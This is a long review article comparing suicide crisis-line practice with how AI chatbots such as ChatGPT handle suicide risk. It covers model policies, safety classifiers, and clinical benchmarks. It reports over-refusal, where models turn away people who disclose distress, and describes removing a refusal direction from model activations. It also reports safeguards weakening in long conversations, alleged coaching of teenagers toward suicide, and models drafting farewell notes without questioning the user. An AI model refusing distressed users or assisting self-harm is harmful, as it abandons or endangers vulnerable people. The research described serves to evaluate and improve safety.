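Shields, Adams and colleagues surveyed 97 staff from all six of Missouri's 988 crisis centres in 2023 and interviewed 28 of them (*Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*, 2025). Staff rated safety planning at least 4.3 out of 5 on average for acceptability, suitability and feasibility, though those with graduate degrees gave somewhat lower scores. The researchers did not know how many staff had received the invitation, and those enthusiastic about safety planning may have been more likely to reply.

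Counsellors mostly described the safety plan as a guide. One did not make callers write anything down, and said the conversation sometimes just got them thinking about what to do later. Others worked the steps into ordinary talk, for example by asking whether holding a pet was calming. But one complained that some colleagues read the template out as written and did not feel responsible if it went badly.

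With a flexible approach, callers could also get less than the trials tested. The plan in the jail trial was a written list in the person's own words, which they can consult in a later crisis. A few remembered suggestions may not work as well. Shields and colleagues did not collect callers' outcomes, so they can't tell whether the changes helped.

Staff also described callers who did not fit the safety plan's headings. Some had nobody to list as a contact. A controlling partner may have cut a caller off from friends. For minors, the centre had to involve a trusted adult, who was often part of the problem. Some regular callers already had a plan and didn't want to go through it again. Parents rang about adult children with psychosis, and one counsellor doubted that a mother who feared for her safety could teach her son coping skills.

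The words "safety plan" made some callers tense up. Questions about access to means of suicide could prompt a caller to say everything was fine, and the emergency step made some think of hospital. One counsellor thought the rules conflicted with the training, which covered the risks of police contact for some racial groups and of hospital for people with past trauma. Staff still had to encourage every caller to review emergency procedures that directed them to 911 or an emergency department.

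### After the call

A follow-up call lets the counsellor find out whether the safety plan worked overnight. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (2022) has published follow-up guidance with a section on safety planning and a sample consent form. Crisis Now, a website about crisis care, reports that the Lifeline also adopted scripts from Madelyn Gould's research team, including some for follow-up calls. Fixed wording makes sense for follow-up because the caller has to understand what they are agreeing to.

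The main study of these calls is *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2018), which covered 550 callers and 41 counsellors at six centres. Gould and colleagues report in their later interview study that 80% of the callers interviewed believed the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and 90.6% said it had kept them safe. Callers were more likely to consider the follow-up a success if the counsellor had discussed places to go for distraction, people to ring, safe use of alcohol and drugs, or reasons for dying.

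That last finding comes from *Crisis Center Follow-Up Calls Reduce Risk of Suicide*, a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center. The title is too strong, because the evidence is callers' own opinions, and callers who were willing to talk through a plan may already have been doing better. The trials of brief contact are better evidence that calling back can help, though they mostly involved people who had harmed themselves.

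Referrals depend on the caller doing something after hanging up. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 376 suicidal and 278 other callers and found that about half of those referred for mental health care used such care afterwards. Hoffberg and colleagues report how uptake varied in the same study:

| Group of callers | Took up a mental health referral |
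|---|---|
| Had health insurance | 59.6% |
| Had no health insurance | 35.6% |
| Already in treatment | 76.7% |
| Not in treatment | 26.1% |

Referral therefore worked least well for the callers who most needed a new connection. Some of those already in treatment may have kept an appointment they would have attended anyway. The interviews took place two weeks after the call on average, too soon for anyone on a long waiting list to have been seen. A quarter of the 151 suicidal callers who did not follow a referral said they had found comparable help elsewhere, so referral uptake understates how many got care.

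Besides lack of insurance, callers' own views of their mental health problems were a significant barrier. Before giving out a number, a counsellor can ask what might stop the caller from going. It is unclear whether extra contact gets more people into care. Homan and colleagues pooled six trials and found that the odds of reaching mental health services were 2.25 times as high with brief help, but the 95% confidence interval (0.71 to 7.17) includes no effect. Even a successful referral may not help the caller, and in the later Lifeline interviews, referrals were not linked to better outcomes.

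### When the danger seems immediate

The Lifeline's policy on imminent risk applies when the counsellor believes that, without urgent action, the caller is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves. Imminent risk may be present when a caller who wishes to die also intends to and is capable of acting on that intent, but the wish alone is not enough. The counsellor should first help the caller to secure their own safety, then use the least invasive step that can keep the caller alive. Calling a relative with the caller's agreement is preferable to sending an ambulance, even one the caller accepts. If everything else fails, the counsellor must send help without consent.

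The policy was partly a response to counsellors doing too little. In one earlier study of eight centres, staff started an emergency rescue for only 37.9% of callers who had taken some action to kill themselves just before ringing.

To see how counsellors handled such calls under the policy, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, collected 491 reports from 132 counsellors at eight centres in 2012. Counsellors worked with the caller on at least one safety measure in 76.4% of calls. A call could involve several of the following steps:

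| Step taken | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Caller acted to reduce the danger, for example by working on a safety plan | 43.6% |
| Caller agreed to a follow-up call | 28.9% |
| Caller agreed to involve someone else | 25.5% |
| Caller agreed to emergency services | 19.1% |
| Counsellor sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration | 24.6% |

The last figure is a share of calls in which counsellors had already judged the caller to be at imminent risk, not of all Lifeline calls. In 39.1% of the 491 calls, the counsellor thought the danger had fallen enough that the caller no longer needed emergency services.

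An attempt was under way in 99 calls. Counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration in 47 of them, and callers accepted emergency help in 30. The other 74 of the 121 dispatches without collaboration (61%) came in calls where the counsellor had not recorded an attempt in progress. In those calls counsellors were acting on a prediction, though some callers may have been minutes away from an attempt.

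How often counsellors took steps without the caller's collaboration also depended on who answered. Volunteers did so in 42.7% of their calls, compared with 23.7% for paid staff. The difference remained after Gould and colleagues allowed for variation between centres and individual counsellors. Volunteers may have received harder calls, but the study also found that counsellors who worked more hours a week took such steps less often. Experience of live calls may make counsellors more confident about continuing to talk.

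In a group of 53 calls that the researchers labelled highest risk, counsellors often knew very little about the caller. They could not say how hopeless the caller felt in 79% of these calls, or whether the caller had plans for the future in 89%. These callers were also the least engaged with the counsellor. Sending help may be the only option when someone stops answering, but counsellors can also end up sending it because the conversation failed. One Missouri centre requires counsellors to consult a colleague or supervisor before they contact emergency services.

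All the figures on these 491 calls come from counsellors' own reports, and nobody followed up the callers. The figures can't show how many dispatches saved a life, how many were unnecessary or how many callers in danger went unrecognised.

### Sending help without consent

The case for dispatch is strongest when a caller has already begun an attempt and is losing consciousness. That caller may be unable to consent, and waiting could be fatal. Even a caller who clearly refuses may feel differently within the hour. In the earlier silent-monitoring study, eight of the 33 callers with an attempt in progress changed their minds during the call. Supporters can also argue that someone who calls a suicide line during an attempt is at least partly asking to be stopped.

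The case weakens as the danger becomes less certain. Suppose that a visit does an amount of good B if the caller would otherwise attempt suicide, and an amount of harm H if not. If p is the probability of an attempt, a visit does more good than harm on average when

p > H / (H + B)

If the harm of an unneeded visit is a tenth of the benefit of a needed one, the counsellor should send help once the probability that it is needed exceeds about 9%. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. An attempt in progress meets either threshold, but many callers with a plan and no attempt under way might not. The formula also leaves out people who hear about the visit and decide never to call.

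The Lifeline prefers less invasive steps partly because involuntary rescue may stigmatise or traumatise callers and deter them from seeking help again. Missouri counsellors said the same about police visits. One called the visits invasive, violating and "downright dangerous for people of different cultures", and said fear of them spread by word of mouth. Another said callers wrongly assumed staff were always looking to call the police, when staff wanted to do "everything but".

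These accounts make the harm credible but do not measure it. Staff hear from people who called despite their fear or became guarded during the call, but not from those who stayed away. Their accounts also do not show how often a police visit injures or traumatises someone. Fear of dispatch could also make required questions less useful, because callers have a reason to hide their risk if they expect disclosure to bring the police.

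Some lines will not involve the police or other emergency services without the caller's consent. Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by and for trans people, has long promised this. The promise gives callers a reason to be candid, but it also means the line may have to accept a refusal from someone who later dies.

Under Samaritans' principle of self-determination, callers keep the right to make decisions about their own lives, including the decision to die. Volunteers can offer to call for help and, if the caller declines, keep listening. The charity has traditionally made exceptions, such as when a caller can no longer decide. Samaritans and the Lifeline may therefore both send an ambulance to a caller who has passed out. They differ over whether to send help to a caller who is lucid, intends to die and refuses it. Comparing death rates between such services would not show which policy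 is right, because people who fear the police probably choose a line that promises not to send them.

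## What AI systems are built and required to do

A person thinking about suicide may open a chatbot instead of calling a crisis line. The chatbot is unlikely to send anyone to help in person. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), as of August 2025 the company could report imminent threats against other people to the police, but it did not report users at risk of suicide because it considers conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private. In not reporting suicide risk, ChatGPT resembles Trans Lifeline more than 988. But when someone calls Trans Lifeline, at least one other person knows the caller is in danger, whereas a ChatGPT user may have told no one else.

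OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million weekly users, that is about 1.35 million people a week, roughly twice the number of contacts that 988 receives in a month.

### The trained reply

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave. In the October 2025 version, every rule has a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Root-level rules come only from the Spec, so neither users nor the developers who build on the model can switch them off. User-level rules are defaults that a user can override.

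Under the Spec's root-level rule on self-harm, the model must not encourage or enable self-harm, should convey that the user is not alone, and must always advise immediate help if the danger is imminent. The rule also applies when a user only hints at risk. One of the Spec's examples is very close to "They'd all be better off without me."

The guidance on supportive manner has only user-level authority. The model should acknowledge feelings and help the user feel heard, without trying to fix the problem. It should avoid judgement, unrealistic reassurance and diagnosis, and never change the subject or end the conversation. Much of this resembles active listening, and it leaves less room for the collaborative problem-solving that suicidal callers also valued.

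Crisis lines must at least ask about suicide, whereas the Spec's minimum is closer to a referral. In one example, a user who has let everyone down again says, "I think I might actually kill myself." The approved reply expresses sympathy, suggests talking to someone the user trusts, and gives the numbers for 988 and a text line, but it contains no questions. A 988 counsellor would have to find out whether the person had already taken some action that day. The Spec's instruction to explore what the user is experiencing leaves room for that question, but a model that learns from examples like this one may learn to refer people without asking.

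Giving a phone number isn't enough. One reply that the Spec rejects includes the correct hotline but opens with "I am not a therapist" and encourages the user to find one. The Spec rejects two others because they try to cheer the user up or change the subject.

In another example, a user who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy something that could be used for suicide. The approved reply doesn't say where to buy it, expresses concern and recommends a crisis line. This caution is sensible, because wrongly assuming that the user is safe could be fatal. But some people who ask such a question only want to buy the item for ordinary use, and a counsellor would probably ask before deciding.

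OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the aim is for models to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed guidance on style.

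The change is limited. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the red lines unchanged and the hierarchy of authority fundamentally the same. The Spec still consists mainly of rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on character. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in hard cases. The same could be said of the older examples on suicide. Most people would agree on how to respond to a plain statement of intent, but it is much harder to know how to respond when a user makes a fifth vague remark that might hint at suicide in a month of chats about job applications.

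The Spec is company policy, which OpenAI can rewrite, but California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions require a crisis protocol.

### The software around the model

The model's reply is only one part of the system. A crisis classifier, software that flags signs of suicide or self-harm in a conversation, can trigger other steps. The table shows how ChatGPT's safeguards divide between rules and judgement.

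| Step | Decided in advance | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Model's reply | No encouragement or instructions, and urgent help if danger is imminent | The model chooses the words and decides whether a vague remark signals risk |
| Crisis line | Which service to offer in which country | The model decides when the conversation calls for it |
| Blocking | Replies that break the safety rules should not reach the user | A classifier estimates how serious the content is |
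| Change of model | Sensitive conversations move to a safer model | OpenAI's systems decide which conversations are sensitive |
| Alert to a named contact | The procedure and the limits on what the alert reveals | Human reviewers decide whether the concern is serious |

In August 2025, ChatGPT directed Americans to 988, people in the United Kingdom to Samaritans, and users elsewhere to a website that lists helplines. A user's location therefore affects whether ChatGPT refers them to a service that does a full risk assessment or one that mainly listens.

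The classifiers that block replies check both the user's request and the model's reply. OpenAI acknowledged that some harmful content got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. Lowering the threshold for blocking would catch more of this content but also cause more false alarms.

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages, or about 500 in every million, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. For every million messages, it would raise 450 true alarms and 9,995 false ones, a positive predictive value of about 4%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would increase that value to about 31%. Recognising what someone has written is easier than predicting an attempt, as the risk scales try to do, but rarity lowers the positive predictive value of both.

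A false alarm that only brings up a hotline card briefly irritates the user, although people who often see the card may stop reading it. An unneeded message to a user's brother could cause alarm and embarrassment, which is a good reason to have a person check before it is sent.

OpenAI also writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the properties of sensitive conversations and of good and bad replies. It uses them to train its models and to measure how often the models' replies fall short. The guides therefore work like a training manual, and the model still composes each reply. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the models' replies or giving advice. When clinicians judged whether particular replies were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so any guide will conflict with some clinicians' judgment on some replies.

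### Long conversations and young users

ChatGPT's safeguards have tended to weaken in long conversations, whereas a counsellor may understand a caller better after half an hour. OpenAI gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks its safety rules. This is a serious flaw in a product that people may confide in for months. Two months later, OpenAI reported that its newest models had held up much better in long conversations.

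Risk can also build up across separate chats. The person who has lost a job might mention feeling like a burden on Monday and ask a harmless-looking question on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

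Across more than 4,000 evaluations, these notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat an innocent question as a warning sign. In OpenAI's own tests, users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

OpenAI applies extra protections for teenagers to users who say at sign-up that they are under 18 and to accounts with parental controls. These protections call for particular care with self-harm, suicide and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert if there are signs of acute distress.

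A teenager can get around the first safeguard by giving a false age. OpenAI (2025) therefore described a plan to predict whether each user is over or under 18. Such a system will sometimes mistake adults for teenagers, and those adults would face limits meant for children.

### When nobody else knows

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents knew about her anxiety, poor sleep and eventually her depression, but that they, her best friend and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had been playing a therapist called Harry.

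ChatGPT had recommended 988 to Rottenberg but left it to her to make contact, and it is unclear whether she did. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a trained person who can get them into care. A counsellor who had heard what Rottenberg wrote could have asked about that night, suggested ringing a friend together, or called back the next day.

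Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Reiley may be right, since confiding in ChatGPT could have relieved some of the pressure to tell someone. But Rottenberg also hid her suicidal thoughts from a human therapist, and she might have told nobody if the chatbot had not been there. She may even have written so freely because she thought nobody would find out. One case isn't enough to tell which of these is true, but the only record of the danger was in a system that could not alert anyone.

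Reiley and her husband did not sue, but many other families have. According to NPR, they claim that chatbots led people to suicide or supported them in it after prolonged interactions. *New ChatGPT rules target self-harm and sexual role play* (Gülen, 2025) describes lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT coached teenagers towards suicide or failed to respond properly when they expressed suicidal thoughts. Coaching would break the Spec's firmest rule on self-harm. A failure to respond properly is harder to define, because it depends on what a chatbot ought to do beyond giving a crisis line number. OpenAI told NPR that it trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect warning signs, refuse harmful information, encourage users to contact a trusted person or a professional, and connect them with local crisis services. Its earlier admission about long conversations is directly relevant to the families' claims,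 which also concern prolonged use.

### Naming a contact in advance

Since May 2026, adults have been able to name one adult as a trusted contact in ChatGPT's settings (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The contact must accept an invitation within a week. If monitoring software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to the contact first, and suggests ways to begin the conversation.

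A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case. If they agree that the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text or app. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to talk about it. It includes no details or transcript of the chat.

Alerting a contact resembles the Lifeline's preference for involving a relative, with the caller's agreement, before sending an ambulance. The user has agreed to the alert in advance, while thinking more clearly, and is told before it goes out. But a user who doesn't want it sent may then play down what they have said or stop writing. The alert can also come too slowly, because OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour and suicidal impulses can change within minutes. It also gives the contact little information, so a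 brother who receives it won't know whether to ring after work or drive over at once.

All of this depends on the user finding the feature. NPR's reporter and her editor had both used ChatGPT without hearing of it. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a colleague new to ChatGPT set up an account, and nothing in the process mentioned a trusted contact. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app. After the reporter corrected it, ChatGPT confirmed that the feature existed.

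OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode. The company said ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when someone types messages that show suicidal thoughts and significant distress. But the contact has a week to accept, so the suggestion may come too late to help that night. Wilcox said it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no figures, so it is impossible to tell how many people at risk have named a contact.

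Apps built for emotional support have a similar problem. In *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, Knysh and Pohrebniak (2026) had three psychologists score six AI apps on how easily a user in crisis could find and use help. The average was 24.9 out of 65, and the best app, Wysa, scored 40.3. Many of the apps put crisis resources behind the chat, and several relied on outside websites with broken or inaccessible links. The psychologists' scores agreed closely, but two of the three wrote the paper and designed the scale, and one author works for Elomia Health. The broken links, however, are easy to verify. People in acute distress find it harder to search through menus, so where an app puts a phone number can matter as much as how it words its reply.

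A more visible feature would still not reach everyone. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, tried Trusted Contact and found the steps simple, though she thought they would be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups she and her colleagues held, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts or survived attempts had asked for this kind of option. But these participants already attended peer support groups and knew what it was like to tell someone.

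Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to name a contact, because many believe they are a burden. She also said that a trained professional helps patients choose a contact. Without that help, someone who has lost a job might name their wife, who doesn't yet know about it, when their brother would be a better choice.

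## Tests of how AI models answer

Anyone who writes to a chatbot about suicide reads its reply, but may never find the trusted-contact setting. Since 2025, researchers and companies have tested many thousands of these replies. Nearly all the tests use invented users or public posts, so they measure what a model writes, not what happens to the person afterwards.

### Fewer invitations to keep talking

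In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 American therapists and trainees played clients and rated the replies of one model, OLMo-2-32b, which the Allen Institute for AI had released that April. Each of the five fictional clients had seven statements, and each statement revealed a new risk factor, such as hopelessness, an earlier suicide attempt or a stressful event. The participants put each statement into their own words, sent it, and checked the reply for five features before sending the next.

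Almost all of the 829 replies showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but only 41% named a specific resource such as a hotline, and 14% invited the client to say more. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When a client mentioned past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. But the odds that a reply acknowledged the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns.

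Judd and colleagues call this "withdrawal" and warn that users may feel dismissed or abandoned. It is milder than a counsellor hanging up, because the chatbot will still answer the next message. But someone who already feels like a burden may take "please contact a professional" as a request to go away.

Every turn made the conversation longer and added a new risk factor, so the study can't show which change made invitations rarer. The clients' statements were also fixed, and only one therapist rated each reply. Sentio's earlier comparison of several chatbots, *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, also found that replies commonly showed empathy but often lacked resources, continuity and acknowledgement of risk. This suggests that the pattern isn't unique to OLMo, though clinicians from Sentio University worked on both studies.

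### Why some models refuse

Some models go further and refuse to engage at all. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 3,247 posts from three collections about suicide and self-harm. A separate model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each reply was a refusal and checked it for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. A reply counted as a refusal if it offered only a referral or a disclaimer. Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the collection, Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%. The other five models hardly ever refused.

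To find out why, the researchers looked at the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. Earlier work had linked refusals of harmful requests to a single direction in these numbers. Goel and colleagues estimated it from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm:

d = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

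The further a post pushed the activations of Phi-4-mini or Llama-3.1-8B in this direction, the more likely that model was to refuse. The researchers then removed the direction from each activation h:

h′ = h − (h · d̂) d̂

Here d̂ is d scaled to a length of 1. In samples chosen to include many refused posts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 30–39% to below 1%. Removing a random direction made little difference. The mechanism that stops these models from helping with harmful requests therefore also makes them turn away people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Goel and colleagues add that this doesn't prove the models interpret a disclosure as a harmful request.

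Removing the mechanism did not produce good replies. The table shows results for the Reddit posts in these samples. The clinicians' protocol had instructions for the model on how to acknowledge the disclosure, check immediate safety and connect the person with support.

| Model and condition | Refused | Named suicide or self-harm | At least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, unchanged | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
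| Phi-4-mini, refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Phi-4-mini, protocol and labels | 1.7% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusal direction removed | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, protocol and labels | 0.5% | 100% | 2.8% |

The labels listed themes in the post, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden, and helped little on their own. Across all the Reddit posts, labels alone cut Llama's refusals from 12.9% to 1.2% but raised the share of faulty replies from 55.5% to 71.8%. Some models given labels recommended irrelevant resources or escalated needlessly. The protocol without labels reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons.

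The protocol also did more than suppress refusals. When the researchers kept it in place but restored the refusal signal in Phi-4-mini, refusals of Reddit posts rose to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a fault. Restoring the signal in Llama did not bring back its refusals, so the protocol may work differently in that model.

The protocol includes much of what the checklist measures, so the near-perfect scores partly show that the models follow instructions. The experiments on activations covered only two small models, and most of the eight models rarely refused in the first place, so the results don't show why a large commercial model might refuse.

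### Recognising a crisis without a full referral

In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported for TIME that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. This matches what Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found in *DistressBench*, a test that the data company Scale AI released the same month.

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and revised an AI model's draft criteria for a good reply to each. Each conversation has about ten criteria, weighted by importance, and a model's score is the share of the total weight it earns. Three AI judges decide by majority whether a reply meets each criterion. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

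The best of 25 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%. The median score was 71.4% and the lowest was 41.2%. Models did well at avoiding harm but much less well at taking useful steps.

| What the criteria covered | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Not moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identifying the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
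| Practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The disclaimer figure is weak evidence about care, even though it looks alarming. The instructions for drafting the criteria required a disclaimer in every conversation, whether or not a clinician would have thought of one.

The figure behind the headlines is 35.3%, the share of conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis but then missed at least one resource that the clinicians had asked for. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete cases. The model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It offered no route in 5.5%, which is about 2% of all the conversations where the model recognised the crisis (0.055 × 0.353). Most of the failures were incomplete or generic guidance.

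Urgency made little difference to the average score, which was 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting on it. One model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a poorly targeted safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations with a pattern of escalation but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have given these blank responses full marks.

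Rein and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise what they left out, by showing 22 models a reply that had failed a criterion beside one that met it. For 85% of the weight lost to failed criteria, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion when given the criterion's wording, but didn't choose that reply as the better message without it. Training a model to understand the criteria would therefore not be enough. The models' preferences differ from the clinicians', and the experiment can't show whose are better.

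### What the companies report

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated 630 replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. On a separate set of more than 1,000 conversations, OpenAI's automated graders judged 91% of the new model's replies compliant with company policy, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5. The company also estimated that non-compliant replies had fallen by 65% in actual use.

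OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses a looser standard, under which a reply passes if it contains nothing the company forbids. The share passing rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for conversations about suicidal intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions. OpenAI built these tests around cases where its existing models did poorly. This makes the failure rates higher than in ordinary use, but it also favours a new model, because OpenAI chose the cases partly because the old model had answered them badly.

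Whether 71% to 77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians is good depends on how often they would agree by chance, which the statistic kappa takes into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Experts agree more easily on what a reply contains than on whether it is good. If two clinicians agree on 74% of replies and each calls half the replies undesirable, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.48. With the same 74% agreement, if each calls only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement is 68% and kappa drops to about 0.19. Clinicians in the DistressBench study reached a kappa of 0.64 when they judged narrow criteria, such as whether a reply named a particular service.

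A new scoring rule can change a company's results as much as a new model does. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 94% for appropriate replies in longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. But it attributes the gain to updated graders that check for crisis referrals and for concerns about the role of AI, so it is unclear how much the replies improved.

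In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were in some respects worse than their predecessors at discussing suicide and self-harm. The company said it had largely fixed this by updating its own app's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user writes anything. Anthropic tests such conversations without that prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies, so the results may look worse than what users of its app see. Users of another company's app built on the same model may not get the fix.

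### Simulated users who can answer back

The users in DistressBench send the same messages regardless of the model's replies. In other tests, a second AI model plays the user and responds to the model under test. One of these, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), put 33 models through conversations of up to 20 turns with the same 200 simulated users, 160 of whom were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse. GPT-4o both played the users and judged the conversations. Its judgments matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of the items that both had scored.

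Nearly every model showed sound clinical judgement, with an average score of 99.8 out of 100. Models differed more in how well they explored the risk, for example by finding out more about the danger and whatever protected the person. Scores on this measure averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The difference between the two measures is close to the distinction between offering sympathy and doing a risk assessment. A prompt asking for a therapeutic approach mainly helped the weaker models, and longer reasoning made no difference on average.

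In tests by Vowels and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score for judgement and exploration, even though its maker had reported worse replies about suicide. These results can both be true because the researchers averaged over several kinds of risk and used their own prompts and criteria. GPT-5.2 had the highest score for suicide alone.

The simulated users are the weakest part of the method. Their language overlapped considerably with that of real people, but the real conversations came from studies that had excluded anyone at risk, so nobody knows how closely the suicidal characters resemble suicidal people. Clinicians also agreed on suicide severity only 65.7% of the time, although they agreed on almost every item about clinical judgement.

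Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with dozens of models. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that current models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. It also reports that most still helped too readily with farewell notes and other tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. If the person who has lost a job asks for help with a letter telling their brother how much he has meant to them, a model may return a polished letter with no question about why they are writing it now.

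Other testers have found the same weakness with indirect signs. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models handled explicit suicide risk better than murkier cases in 300 role plays that fifty clinicians designed for the company mpathic. Common Sense Media (2025) tested four chatbots through teenagers' accounts and found that their answers about suicidal thoughts had improved significantly, but that they missed signs of other mental health problems that came up piece by piece. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes a study of nine chatbots and 810 simulated conversations, which found that replies could reinforce a vulnerable user's harmful patterns of thought.

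Newer models have replaced many of those tested. OpenAI's October 2025 figures concern GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the company had moved on to GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. OpenAI says Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when danger emerges from the context, but that claim covers several kinds of harm. Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its most recent replacements, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), came out after all the independent tests described here. OLMo-2-32b, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are also well behind current models.

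That makes the exact percentages out of date, but the problems may remain. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9% on DistressBench, lower than version 1.2, and Anthropic's own report shows that a model's replies about suicide can get worse while it improves at other things.

### What happens in long conversations

The evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards now work better in long conversations comes from OpenAI itself. In October 2025, the company estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. It did not define reliability or give the number of conversations, so outsiders can't check the estimate. These were unusually hard cases, so the estimate does not mean that one in twenty long conversations fails in ordinary use.

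Independent evidence that models answer worse as a conversation goes on is limited, despite the attention the problem gets. On DistressBench, models averaged 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations, most of which had three user messages, but the longer conversations may have been harder. Rein and colleagues tried to measure decline from turn to turn but gave up because clinicians who rated individual turns agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of about 0.03).

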